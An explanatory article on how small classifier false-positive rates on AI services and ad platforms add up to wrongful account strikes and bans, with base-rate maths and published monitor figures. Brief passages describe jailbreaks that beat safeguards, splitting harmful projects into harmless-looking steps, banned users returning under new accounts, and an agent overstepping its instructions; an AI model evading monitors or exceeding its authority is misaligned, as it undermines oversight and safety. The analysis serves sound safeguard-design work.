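# How Classifier False Positives Add Up to Wrongful Account Penalties

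## From a flagged request to a banned account

Online platforms and AI companies enforce many of their rules with classifiers, automated systems that score a piece of content, such as an advertisement or a request to an AI model, and decide whether it appears to break a rule. Companies rely on classifiers because no staff could read all the traffic. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the classifiers guarding its Claude models must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write.

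A false positive occurs when a classifier marks a harmless request as a violation. A single false positive usually does the user little harm, such as a refused answer, a delay or an advertisement that does not run. The harm grows when the company keeps a record. Some companies count the marks against each account and warn, suspend or ban the account holder once the total reaches a certain level, so a customer who broke no rule can lose an account through several small errors. How often these wrongful penalties occur depends on the company's counting rule and the customer's volume of requests as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

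### One request through the chain

Suppose a hospital's IT administrator asks an AI model how a certain strain of ransomware spreads through a network. A classifier gives the request a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a closer resemblance to content that breaks the rules. The operator has set a threshold of 0.8, and the classifier flags every request that scores above it, including this one. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch more real violations but also flag more harmless requests. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a coding model, OpenAI said it had set one classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work as a result.

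Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's stored memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never wrote can trigger a flag.

After a classifier flags a request, the operator may act on that request alone. It can block the answer or use a fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. This request-level enforcement need not affect the account. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

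The flag becomes a strike when the operator records it against the administrator's account and counts it towards a penalty. A strike rule sets the number of strikes that brings each penalty, and usually a look-back window, the period after which a strike expires. If the ransomware question is the administrator's third strike inside the window, the operator may respond with account-level enforcement, which means a warning, restriction, suspension or ban. The administrator can then appeal, and the operator upholds or reverses the penalty. Users can see when a request is blocked, but they often cannot see whether the block added to their record. Companies publish much less about this step than about their classifiers.

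### What an error rate measures

In this invented example, a service has 2,000 accounts, and each sends 1,000 requests in a month. Two of the accounts, or one in 1,000, are abusive. The classifier flags 0.05% of the requests from a benign account and 5% of those from an abusive one. The 5% is low because abusers also make ordinary requests. Of the two abusive accounts' 2,000 requests, 125 break a rule, and the classifier flags 99 of these plus one harmless request. Across the whole service, the month then looks like this.

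| | Breaks a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 1,998,875 | 1,998,901 |
| Total | 125 | 1,999,875 | 2,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, here 1,000 out of 1,999,875, or 0.05%. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags, here 99 out of 125, or 79%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 99 out of 1,099, or 9%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are violations, here 1 in 16,000. Measured by account, it is 1 in 1,000.

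In the table, the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, yet 91% of its flags are wrong. Harmless requests outnumber violations so heavily that the few flagged by mistake still far outnumber the violations it catches.

The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per request, per session or per customer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent. A customer who asks an AI agent to work through a long task may generate 100 requests in one session, which gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. Over the month's 1,000 requests, that chance rises to 39%. If the service bans accounts at three flags, an innocent customer has a 1.4% chance of being banned within the month. An engineer counting requests, a product manager counting sessions and a support desk counting banned customers could therefore report error rates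 of 0.05%, 4.9% and 1.4% for the same classifier at the same setting.

Even a rate per request depends on which harmless requests the tester chose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with its safeguards on and found that it allowed 95.3% of benign biology requests. That is a refusal rate of almost 5%, a hundred times the rate in the invented example. SecureBio's refusal rate includes answers that merely avoided the question, and its test set covers a sensitive subject, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic, though it is closer to what a working biologist could expect.

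### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic count

Google has the most explicit strike rule of the three companies, which it applies to Google Ads. It announced the rule in *Piloting a new 'strikes' system to address repeat ad policy violations* (2021), at first for three policies on matters such as forged documents, drugs and weapons. The rule now covers fifteen policies, including clickbait and personal loans, according to Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations*. Google's models remove some ads automatically and send the more delicate cases to trained reviewers.

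For a first violation, Google only issues a warning and removes the advertisement. If the advertiser breaks the same policy again, Google issues a first strike and puts the account on hold for three days, when no advertisements run. Another violation within 90 days of the first strike leads to a second strike and a seven-day hold. One more within 90 days of the second strike leads to a third strike, and Google suspends the account. A third strike therefore takes four detections, and because each strike starts a new 90-day period, the first and third can be almost six months apart. Google counts strikes separately for each policy. For conduct it considers egregious, such as phishing, it suspends the account immediately.

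A hold does not expire on its own, so the advertiser must either fix the advertisements and sign an acknowledgement, or appeal. Signing gets the advertisements running again but leaves the strike in place, while a successful appeal removes it. An innocent advertiser who doubts that an appeal will work may well sign, and the false positive then counts towards the next penalty.

OpenAI follows a similar procedure for its API, which other businesses use to build products on its models, but publishes fewer numbers. It introduced the procedure with GPT-5 and applies it mainly to suspicious biological and chemical activity. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI does not state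 how many requests count as "repeatedly", or whether that number depends on how many requests the organisation makes overall.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which apply to the API models it rates as most dangerous in cybersecurity, OpenAI can withdraw access for seven days while it reviews traffic above a certain level of suspicion. A customer who needs access sooner has to contact support. A biology company gets a week to find out what went wrong, but a security company may first learn of a problem from error messages. OpenAI warns on the same page that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate research.

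The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes a fuller design, for a coding agent. A fast topical classifier first checks whether each prompt and each answer concerns cybersecurity. If so, a slower language model, called a reasoning monitor, sorts the content by a written taxonomy. The lowest category, low-risk dual use, covers legitimate or educational security work that could also help an attacker. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning, and harmful actions include working malware and credential theft. Depending on the result, OpenAI may send the request to a less capable model.

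OpenAI also uses the monitor's output to track each account's risk over time through strikes, with a path to expert review. A flagged session triggers deeper automated analysis and, for certain high-risk cases, review by a person. OpenAI weighs the potential for harm and the user's apparent intent, then chooses among a warning, a restriction, a suspension and a ban. The review is important because only 37% of the monitor's flags were correct on a deliberately hard set of test prompts. OpenAI promises human review only for certain cases, so it can presumably warn or restrict a user without it.

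OpenAI has described a stricter process for violence. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it wrote that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and earlier behaviour, before deciding on a ban. For other violations, OpenAI may send a warning with a deadline and close the account if the problem continues. An innocent user's protection therefore varies within one company, by product and by subject.

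Anthropic publishes less about how it counts violations. It says that warnings to API customers depend on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account", and it lists repeated violations among its grounds for a ban. A business that serves 50,000 people through one API account therefore counts as one customer, although Anthropic suggests that such businesses attach a coded identifier to each user so that it can trace violations more precisely. Anthropic does not say whether the threshold is a number of violations or a share of requests. The difference matters for a large customer, whose false positives could exceed a fixed number while remaining a small share of its requests.

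### What changed after February 2026

OpenAI has kept the outline of the Codex design in later models and made it stricter. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a monitoring system that combines biology and cybersecurity. It keeps the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor and adds activation classifiers, which read patterns inside the model while it writes. If the patterns suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check confirms this or rules it out. On enforcement, the card refers to accounts that reach "defined" risk thresholds, where OpenAI had written of strikes in February. It also lists milder measures that come before suspension, such as extra monitoring, tighter blocking and an invitation to join a trusted access programme, which gives verified users looser safeguards.

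The GPT-5.6 safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that this gets in the way of benign users. A security engineer who switched models and changed nothing else could therefore see many more blocks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI warned of false alarms on work with no obvious link to cybersecurity and on long-running agent tasks.

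The September card for GPT-6 Astra kept the same enforcement ladder and described a further step. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests, including most of the dual-use help it gives other users, and the monitors consider more context. This is milder than a ban and seems appropriate for a real attacker. But a customer rated higher risk because of false positives would also face more refusals, and if those refusals count toward the rating, the error could reinforce itself. OpenAI does not say whether they do. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists cards published since then, including one for GPT-6 Cyber, so the details may have changed again.

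### Why companies count across requests

Despite these hazards, companies have good reasons for penalizing accounts rather than only blocking bad requests.

One reason is that a single flag is poor evidence about a person. In the invented example, a ban at the first flag would remove the two abusive accounts but also about 790 of the 1,998 innocent ones. Over 1,000 requests, an abusive account collects about 50 flags on average and a benign account collects half a flag. A company that counts flags before acting can therefore tell the two apart with far more confidence than one that reacts to each flag, which protects innocent users as well as exposing abusive ones.

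Serious misuse also tends to take many requests. In its threat model for biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and it argued in the GPT-5.6 card that "frequent refusals or bans would create meaningful friction". It estimated that cyberattacks would take dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, so it assesses cyber risk by operation or campaign rather than by single action. Anthropic similarly says that automated influence operations may look like violations only in aggregate.

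The fact that campaigns are long does not show that adding up flags is a good way to find them. If an attacker splits a harmful project into steps that are each permissible, none of the steps may be flagged, and the count stays at zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card calls this problem mosaic decomposition and describes it as under-studied. Detecting such a project requires reading the requests together. Anthropic does something similar by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for concerns about the whole account. A strike rule is a cruder tool that catches people who keep asking for forbidden things.

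The strike rule is easiest to justify against persistent abusers, because a block alone doesn't stop them from trying again. During testing of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK government's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to build a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. If a hypothetical safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an abuser who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the company bans the account at the third blocked attempt, the chance falls to 3% per account, and the abuser would need 67 accounts to make 200 attempts. OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it judged the remaining risk from jailbreaks acceptable, partly because people who find one still face detection and enforcement.

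A ban does less good if new accounts are easy to get. OpenAI lists the return of banned users under new identities among its residual risks, and it asks API customers to stop blocked users from signing up again. A ban may hurt an honest customer more than an abuser, because the customer usually keeps everything in one account, while the abuser can prepare spares. False positives also make real attackers harder to find, because they add to the cases reviewers must work through, a problem OpenAI compares to a needle in a haystack.

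OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse" tool, mainly because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Differences in request volume make it coarser. The comparison between 50 flags and half a flag holds only when both accounts send 1,000 requests. A benign account that sends 100,000 requests at the same 0.05% flag rate also gets 50 flags, so a rule based only on the number of flags treats its owner the same as the abuser.

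## How small error rates grow with repeated use

Heavy users are at risk of a wrongful ban far below 100,000 requests, and making ten times as many requests can raise that risk several hundredfold.

### From one flag to three

Let p be the false-positive rate and n the number of harmless requests a customer sends. Each request has a probability of 1 − p of passing without a flag. If the errors are independent, so that a flag on one request makes a flag on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n requests pass is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. What remains is the chance of at least one false flag:

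P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

All the calculations below assume that a classifier's errors are independent. Real classifiers violate this assumption because their errors tend to fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

When n is small, a customer's chance of at least one false flag in n requests is close to n times p, the false positive rate per request. The chance then rises more slowly, because more of the new flags land on customers who already have one. It reaches one half at about 0.69/p requests, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is 1,386 requests at a rate of 0.05%, 182 at 0.38% and 69 at 1%.

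A strike rule needs the chance of k or more flags. The chance of exactly j flags among n requests follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly j flags) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here p^j is the chance that j particular requests are flagged, (1 − p)^(n − j) is the chance that the others are not, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose the j flagged requests. Adding up their product for every j below k and subtracting the sum from 1 gives the chance of k or more flags.

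When n is large and p is small, a simpler formula, the Poisson distribution, gives almost the same answer. It needs only the expected number of flags, λ = np. For three strikes it becomes:

P(three or more flags) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The results of the two methods never differ by more than p, so at 0.05% the difference is negligible. The Poisson method also works when a customer's requests carry different risks, because λ is then the sum of their probabilities. Someone who sends 900 cooking questions with practically no risk and 100 chemistry questions at 0.5% each has a λ of 0.5, the same as someone who sends 1,000 requests at 0.05%. If several classifiers can each add a strike, their rates add up too.

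| False-positive rate | Outcome | 100 requests | 1,000 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | At least one flag | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | Three or more | 0.002% | 1.4% | 88% |
| 0.38% | At least one flag | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.38% | Three or more | 0.7% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | At least one flag | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | Three or more | 7.9% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

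While λ, the expected number of false flags, is well below 1, the chance of at least three flags is roughly λ³/6, so it grows with the cube of the number of requests. At a 0.05% error rate, going from 100 requests to 1,000 multiplies the chance by about 700. A three-strike rule therefore protects occasional users extremely well but heavy users hardly at all. Three flags become more likely than not once λ passes 2.67, which takes about 5,350 requests at a 0.05% error rate, 700 at 0.38% and 270 at 1%. That is less than four times the number of requests needed for one flag to become more likely than not.

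The formula can also be used to find the false-positive rate needed to meet a target. To keep the chance of three or more false flags below 1% for an innocent account with 10,000 requests, the operator would need a rate of about 0.0044%, or one error in 23,000 requests.

### What the published rates measure

The two lower rates in the table match figures Anthropic published for classifiers meant to block help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules. The researchers tested a chemical-weapons version on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over a model with no classifiers, or about 19 more refused conversations.

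An earlier prototype, which the team had tuned to resist attacks, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The team lowered the rate by writing many more rules about harmless content, resetting the thresholds and varying the training examples more widely. A version built this way to cover a wider range of weapons refused about 1.74%.

The lower rate, 0.05% of queries flagged, comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It was measured by running a newer system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the results.

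The system checks exchanges in two stages. A probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes as it writes, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. If that score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system refuses only if the combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier, is high. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges were flagged. Using the probe alone at the same threshold would have caused about a hundred times as many refusals.

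The cascade does not seem to account for the whole fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes as an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues compared their own systems on production traffic. An input-and-output pair like the one from 2025 refused 0.073%, a single classifier that reads the user's input and the model's answer together refused 0.038%, a two-stage version of it refused 0.036%, and the final system with the probe refused 0.050%. Adding the second stage barely changed the refusal rate. It mainly reduced computation, from 150% of what the older pair used to 28%, and the probe brought that down to 3.5%.

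Most of the fall therefore happened before the cascade was introduced. Part of it may come from a change in units, since the 2025 figure is per conversation and the 2026 figure is per query. If the average conversation contained five queries, 0.38% of conversations would be roughly 0.08% of queries, close to the 0.073% that the later team measured for the older design.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a cleaner example of a cascade. In its auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The same model then reconsiders anything it blocked, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4%.

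The second stage reviews only what the first stage blocked, so it can clear flags but not add any. Using this stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% figure as the share of all queries refused, which presumably includes some correct refusals, although Anthropic described it in its announcement as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If 0.02% of traffic consisted of real violations and the system caught every one, the false-positive rate would be 0.03%. The 0.05% figure is therefore best read as a ceiling on the average false-positive rate. Researchers could estimate the false-positive rate by checking a sample of flagged production traffic and removing the real violations.

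Some refusals fall between a correct flag and an error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes two kinds of request that the company deliberately blocks in Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it released in June 2026. These are dual-use work, such as virology, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. A student whose question falls in that margin would call the refusal a false positive, while an engineer might record it as intended behavior. If such flags counted as strikes, they would damage the student's account as much as errors would.

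An average over all traffic can also hide how unevenly a safeguard affects users. Anthropic estimated that another Fable 5 safeguard, aimed at people using the model to develop frontier AI, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests. Anthropic first planned to keep the interventions invisible, so the people affected could not have counted them, but it later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible.

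*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals, recommends reporting the share of attacks caught in each attack family at a strict false-positive limit, together with the false-positive rate observed on harmless traffic like the traffic the system will meet. That observed rate is the p in the formulas. Researchers often summarise a detector with AUROC instead, the probability that the detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless request. AUROC gives little information about how the detector performs when only a tiny share of harmless requests may be flagged.

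Anthropic's newer figures are harder to use. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August it cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because it now allows the model to search for software vulnerabilities. The August and September figures are relative, so they do not show how many harmless requests the classifiers still flag.

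### One million innocent accounts

To see which users a 0.05% false positive rate harms, consider a hypothetical service that has a million innocent accounts and bans an account at three flags. In one month, 900,000 accounts send 100 requests each, 90,000 send 1,000 each, and 10,000 send 10,000 each.

| Requests per account | Accounts | False flags | Chance of a ban | Wrongful bans |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
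| 100 | 900,000 | 45,000 | 0.002% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 1.4% | 1,290 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 88% | 8,750 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 1.0% | 10,060 |

The false flags are spread almost evenly over the three groups, but 87% of the wrongful bans fall on the heaviest users, who make up 1% of accounts and send 36% of the requests. In the lightest group, 45,000 false flags lead to only 18 bans, because hardly anyone there is flagged more than once.

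An operator who looks only at average use could easily underestimate wrongful bans. The average account sends 280 requests. If every account sent exactly that number, the rule would wrongly ban about 410 people, but the real total is about 24 times higher. A survey of randomly chosen customers would also look reassuring, since nine in ten would come from a group in which one account in 50,000 is banned.

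A more accurate classifier produces fewer wrongful bans, but a larger share of them fall on the heaviest users. If the operator cuts false flags by 60%, to a rate of 0.02%, wrongful bans fall by 92% in the middle group, to about 100, but by only 63% in the heaviest group, to about 3,230. The heaviest users then account for 97% of all wrongful bans.

### What strike expiry changes

If strikes never expire, a one-month estimate understates the risk. A light user who sends 100 requests a month can expect 0.6 false flags in a year, which gives a 2.3% chance of reaching three. After five years at that rate, the user can expect 3 false flags and has a 58% chance of reaching three. Under a lifetime count, nearly all users who follow the rules will lose their accounts if they stay long enough.

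A look-back window limits this accumulation. Suppose the same million accounts keep the same monthly volume for a year, and the operator bans an account as soon as it gets three flags within one window. The approximate number of wrongful bans over the year is as follows.

| Requests per month | No expiry | Three-month window | One-month window |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20,800 | 4,200 | 600 |
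| 1,000 | 84,400 | 65,800 | 28,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All | 115,200 | 80,000 | 39,200 |

Letting flags expire helps light users most. A one-month window spares 97% of the light users who would lose their accounts under a lifetime count, but only about two-thirds of such users in the middle group. The heaviest users collect five false flags in an average month and are still almost certain to be banned within the year. Even a one-day window would ban about 5% of them each month. Under the one-month window, most of the heaviest users are banned in the first month, so the middle group has the most bans over the whole year.

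A window that slides forward with each new flag leads to more bans than a count that resets on the first of each month, because it also catches three flags split across a reset. For the lightest group, the sliding window produces almost three times as many bans. Google's renewable 90-day periods for advertisers can likewise catch a chain of strikes that a fixed three-month window would miss.

### How agents multiply requests

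Ten thousand requests a month would be a lot for someone typing questions into a chatbot, but much less so for someone using an AI agent, which calls the model in a loop. The model reads the task and calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a test, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Each pass through the loop is another request.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex over about eight months. The logs contain 357,161 model calls, or about 8,300 per developer. That is roughly 1,000 a month, which puts the average developer in the middle group of the example. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a developer making 8,300 calls has a 78% chance of three or more false flags if strikes never expire. The researchers logged their own daily work, so the figures may not fit other developers, and the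 average hides large differences among the 43.

Each request a developer typed led to 8.8 model calls on average. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft's Deep Research agent made 9.38 calls per user message, and the application issued 89% of all calls without new human input. In ordinary enterprise chat, the ratio was 2.49.

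The more calls each prompt triggers, the more likely a person is to be falsely flagged, even if their habits stay the same. Someone who types 1,000 harmless prompts a month has a 1.4% chance of at least three false flags if each prompt leads to one call, a 13% chance at the chat ratio, and an 81% chance at the coding ratio.

The longest sessions carry much of the risk, as a comparison of the two sets of measurements shows.

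| Workload | Median session | 99th-percentile session | Chance of a false flag in the longer session, at 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft enterprise chat | 3 calls | 52 calls | 2.6% |
| Microsoft Deep Research | 13 calls | 160 calls | 7.7% |
| Coding agents, Zhu and colleagues | about 16 calls | over 1,100 calls | 42% |

Agents that run in the cloud also make many model calls per session. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub, contains 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session. One model call can launch several tools at once. Zhu and colleagues measured 1.2 tool calls per model call, and at that ratio a session would involve about 38 model calls. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

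The number of turns depends on the model, even for the same work. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle a changing workload, GLM-5.3 took a median of 161 turns per trial and Claude Opus took 37. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per turn, the chance of at least one false flag per trial is 7.7% with GLM-5.3 and 1.8% with Opus. The extra turns did not mean more finished work, so a user can face a higher risk of a penalty without getting more done.

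The size of this effect depends on what the operator checks and counts. Anthropic checks "every user request" to its Fable models, as it does for Opus, but does not say whether each step of an agent's loop is a separate request. If a company counted at most one strike for each prompt a person typed, the loop would add far fewer strikes. The assumption that errors are independent is also weaker for agents, because the model rereads the whole conversation at each step and one suspicious passage could be flagged several times.

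The rate per call implied by Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions also depends on session length. If exactly 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard and every session had 83 calls, the average in the coding trace, the rate would be about 0.06% per call. With 16 calls, the typical number, it would be about 0.3%. Over 10,000 calls, the expected number of flags would be six at the lower rate and thirty at the higher.

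False positives also accumulate in Claude Code's automatic mode. Anthropic wrote that a 0.4% false-positive rate "sounds small" but would be a serious problem in long tasks if each error ended the session. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 33% over 100 checked actions and 98% over 1,000. Anthropic therefore lets the agent try another approach after a block and stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so a false positive usually leads to one retry.

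## How many penalised accounts are really abusive

A strike rule bans some innocent accounts along with abusive ones, and a company can defend a few wrongful bans more easily if nearly all its bans are deserved. The rule's precision is the share of banned accounts that were abusive. With the same classifier and three-strike limit, precision can be 98% or 0.1%, depending on how many requests customers send.

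### Bayes' rule for a single flag

Suppose a classifier has just flagged a request. The probability that the request really breaks a rule depends on the recall R, the false-positive rate p and the base rate r. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

precision = (R × r) / (R × r + p × (1 − r))

The numerator is the share of all requests that break a rule and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged anyway. In the invented service, R is 79%, r is 1 in 16,000 and p is 0.05%, so about 0.005% of all requests are correctly flagged and about 0.05% are wrongly flagged. Roughly one flag in eleven is correct, which matches the 9% found earlier by counting.

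Bayes' rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds of a violation after a flag = odds before the flag × R / p

R / p is the likelihood ratio. Here it is about 1,600, so the classifier is about 1,600 times as likely to flag a violation as a harmless request. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but the odds that a request is a violation start at 1 to 16,000, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 10.

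Precision depends on the base rate in the traffic as well as the classifier's likelihood ratio, so a precision figure from one setting is a poor guide to precision in another. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of phishing websites, uses the formula above to show that precision falls whenever the base rate falls, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives figures for detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an AI model. The better of two fine-tuned detectors had a precision of 89% when one input in ten was an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000, although its recall was about 75 times its false-positive rate throughout.

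### A million accounts under three strikes

The formula also works for accounts. The base rate becomes the share of accounts that are abusive, recall becomes the chance that an abusive account reaches three flags, and the false-positive rate becomes the chance that an innocent one does, calculated with the binomial formula. Suppose there are a million accounts, 1,000 of them abusive, and all send the same number of requests.

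| Requests per account | Abusive accounts banned | Innocent accounts banned | Share of bans deserved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 882 | 20 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 14,300 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 874,500 | 0.1% |

The rule bans 88% of abusive accounts at 100 requests and practically all of them at 1,000, so further traffic adds almost only innocent accounts to the total. The likelihood ratio of a ban falls from about 45,000 at 100 requests to 70 at 1,000 and 1.1 at 10,000. At that point a ban is almost worthless as evidence, because banning accounts at random would also be right 0.1% of the time.

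Real services have both light and heavy users. The earlier example had a million innocent accounts, nine in ten of which sent 100 requests a month. If we add 1,000 abusive accounts, split among the three groups in the same proportions, the rule bans about 890 abusive accounts and 10,060 innocent ones. An auditor checking a random sample of the bans would find that about 8% were deserved, and might well blame the classifier. Yet among the lightest users, who make up 90% of customers, 98% of the bans are correct. Abusers may be heavier users than other people, but this would barely change the overall share of correct bans, because there are only 1,000 abusers to ban.

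At 1,000 requests per account, 9% of the flags are correct but only 6.5% of the bans are. The figure for flags is higher because each abusive account contributes about 50 correct flags but only one ban. A company that publishes the share of its flags that are correct may therefore give too favourable a picture of how it treats customers. Banning at the third flag is still 26 times as precise as banning at the first, which would be right only 0.25% of the time.

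The share of bans that are deserved depends on the base rate of abusive accounts, which no operator knows exactly. At 1,000 requests per account, 41% of bans would be deserved if one account in 100 were abusive, and 0.7% if one in 10,000 were. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation and similar fraud, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, with separate figures where base rates differ. It also notes that checking only the important moments in an interaction raises the effective base rate. OpenAI's topical classifier has a similar effect when it passes only cybersecurity content to the slower monitor.

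For 90% of bans to be deserved when each account makes 1,000 requests, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 11,000. At 10,000 requests per account, the limit is about one in 112,000.

### The argument in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers reached a standard of about that size in 1999 for a related problem. Intrusion detection systems read a computer network's logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that, contrary to what people in the field had thought, the limiting factor for these systems was their false-alarm rate.

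In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through a small installation with a few dozen users that generates a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it has a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson compared his requirement with published test results and found several detectors with false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few signature-based systems, which look for known attack patterns, came close.

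The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring r in the formula. Axelsson illustrated it with a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson said surprised him too.

His argument applies quite well to AI services. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log records without a matching rise in intrusions. Agents have a similar effect when they turn one typed prompt into nine requests. He also acknowledged that treating ten records as one event was a choice, and that a detailed study would need different units for different attacks. Similarly, an error rate depends on whether it is measured per request, per session or per customer.

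Axelsson worried that a security officer who receives too many false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms. He cited studies of industrial plants, where operators had mostly stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. But an automatic strike rule will keep suspending accounts at a precision of 2% just as it did at 98%, unless someone measures the precision and intervenes.

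*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* moved the problem from events to users. Hackers make up a small proportion of users, so even someone flagged by a good system may be more likely innocent than not. Responding to every alarm is costly, while ignoring them all makes the system useless, so the article analyses policies of waiting before responding. A three-strike rule is a crude version of such a policy. Its weakness is that innocent heavy users also collect flags while the company waits.

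### What OpenAI has measured

Few companies publish the precision of their safety classifiers. OpenAI has done so for the reasoning monitors used to determine whether biology or cybersecurity content violates its policies.

| OpenAI system card | What was tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyber monitor, user prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
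| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyber monitor, model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Whole biology system | 94.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Whole cyber system | 80.6% | Not given |

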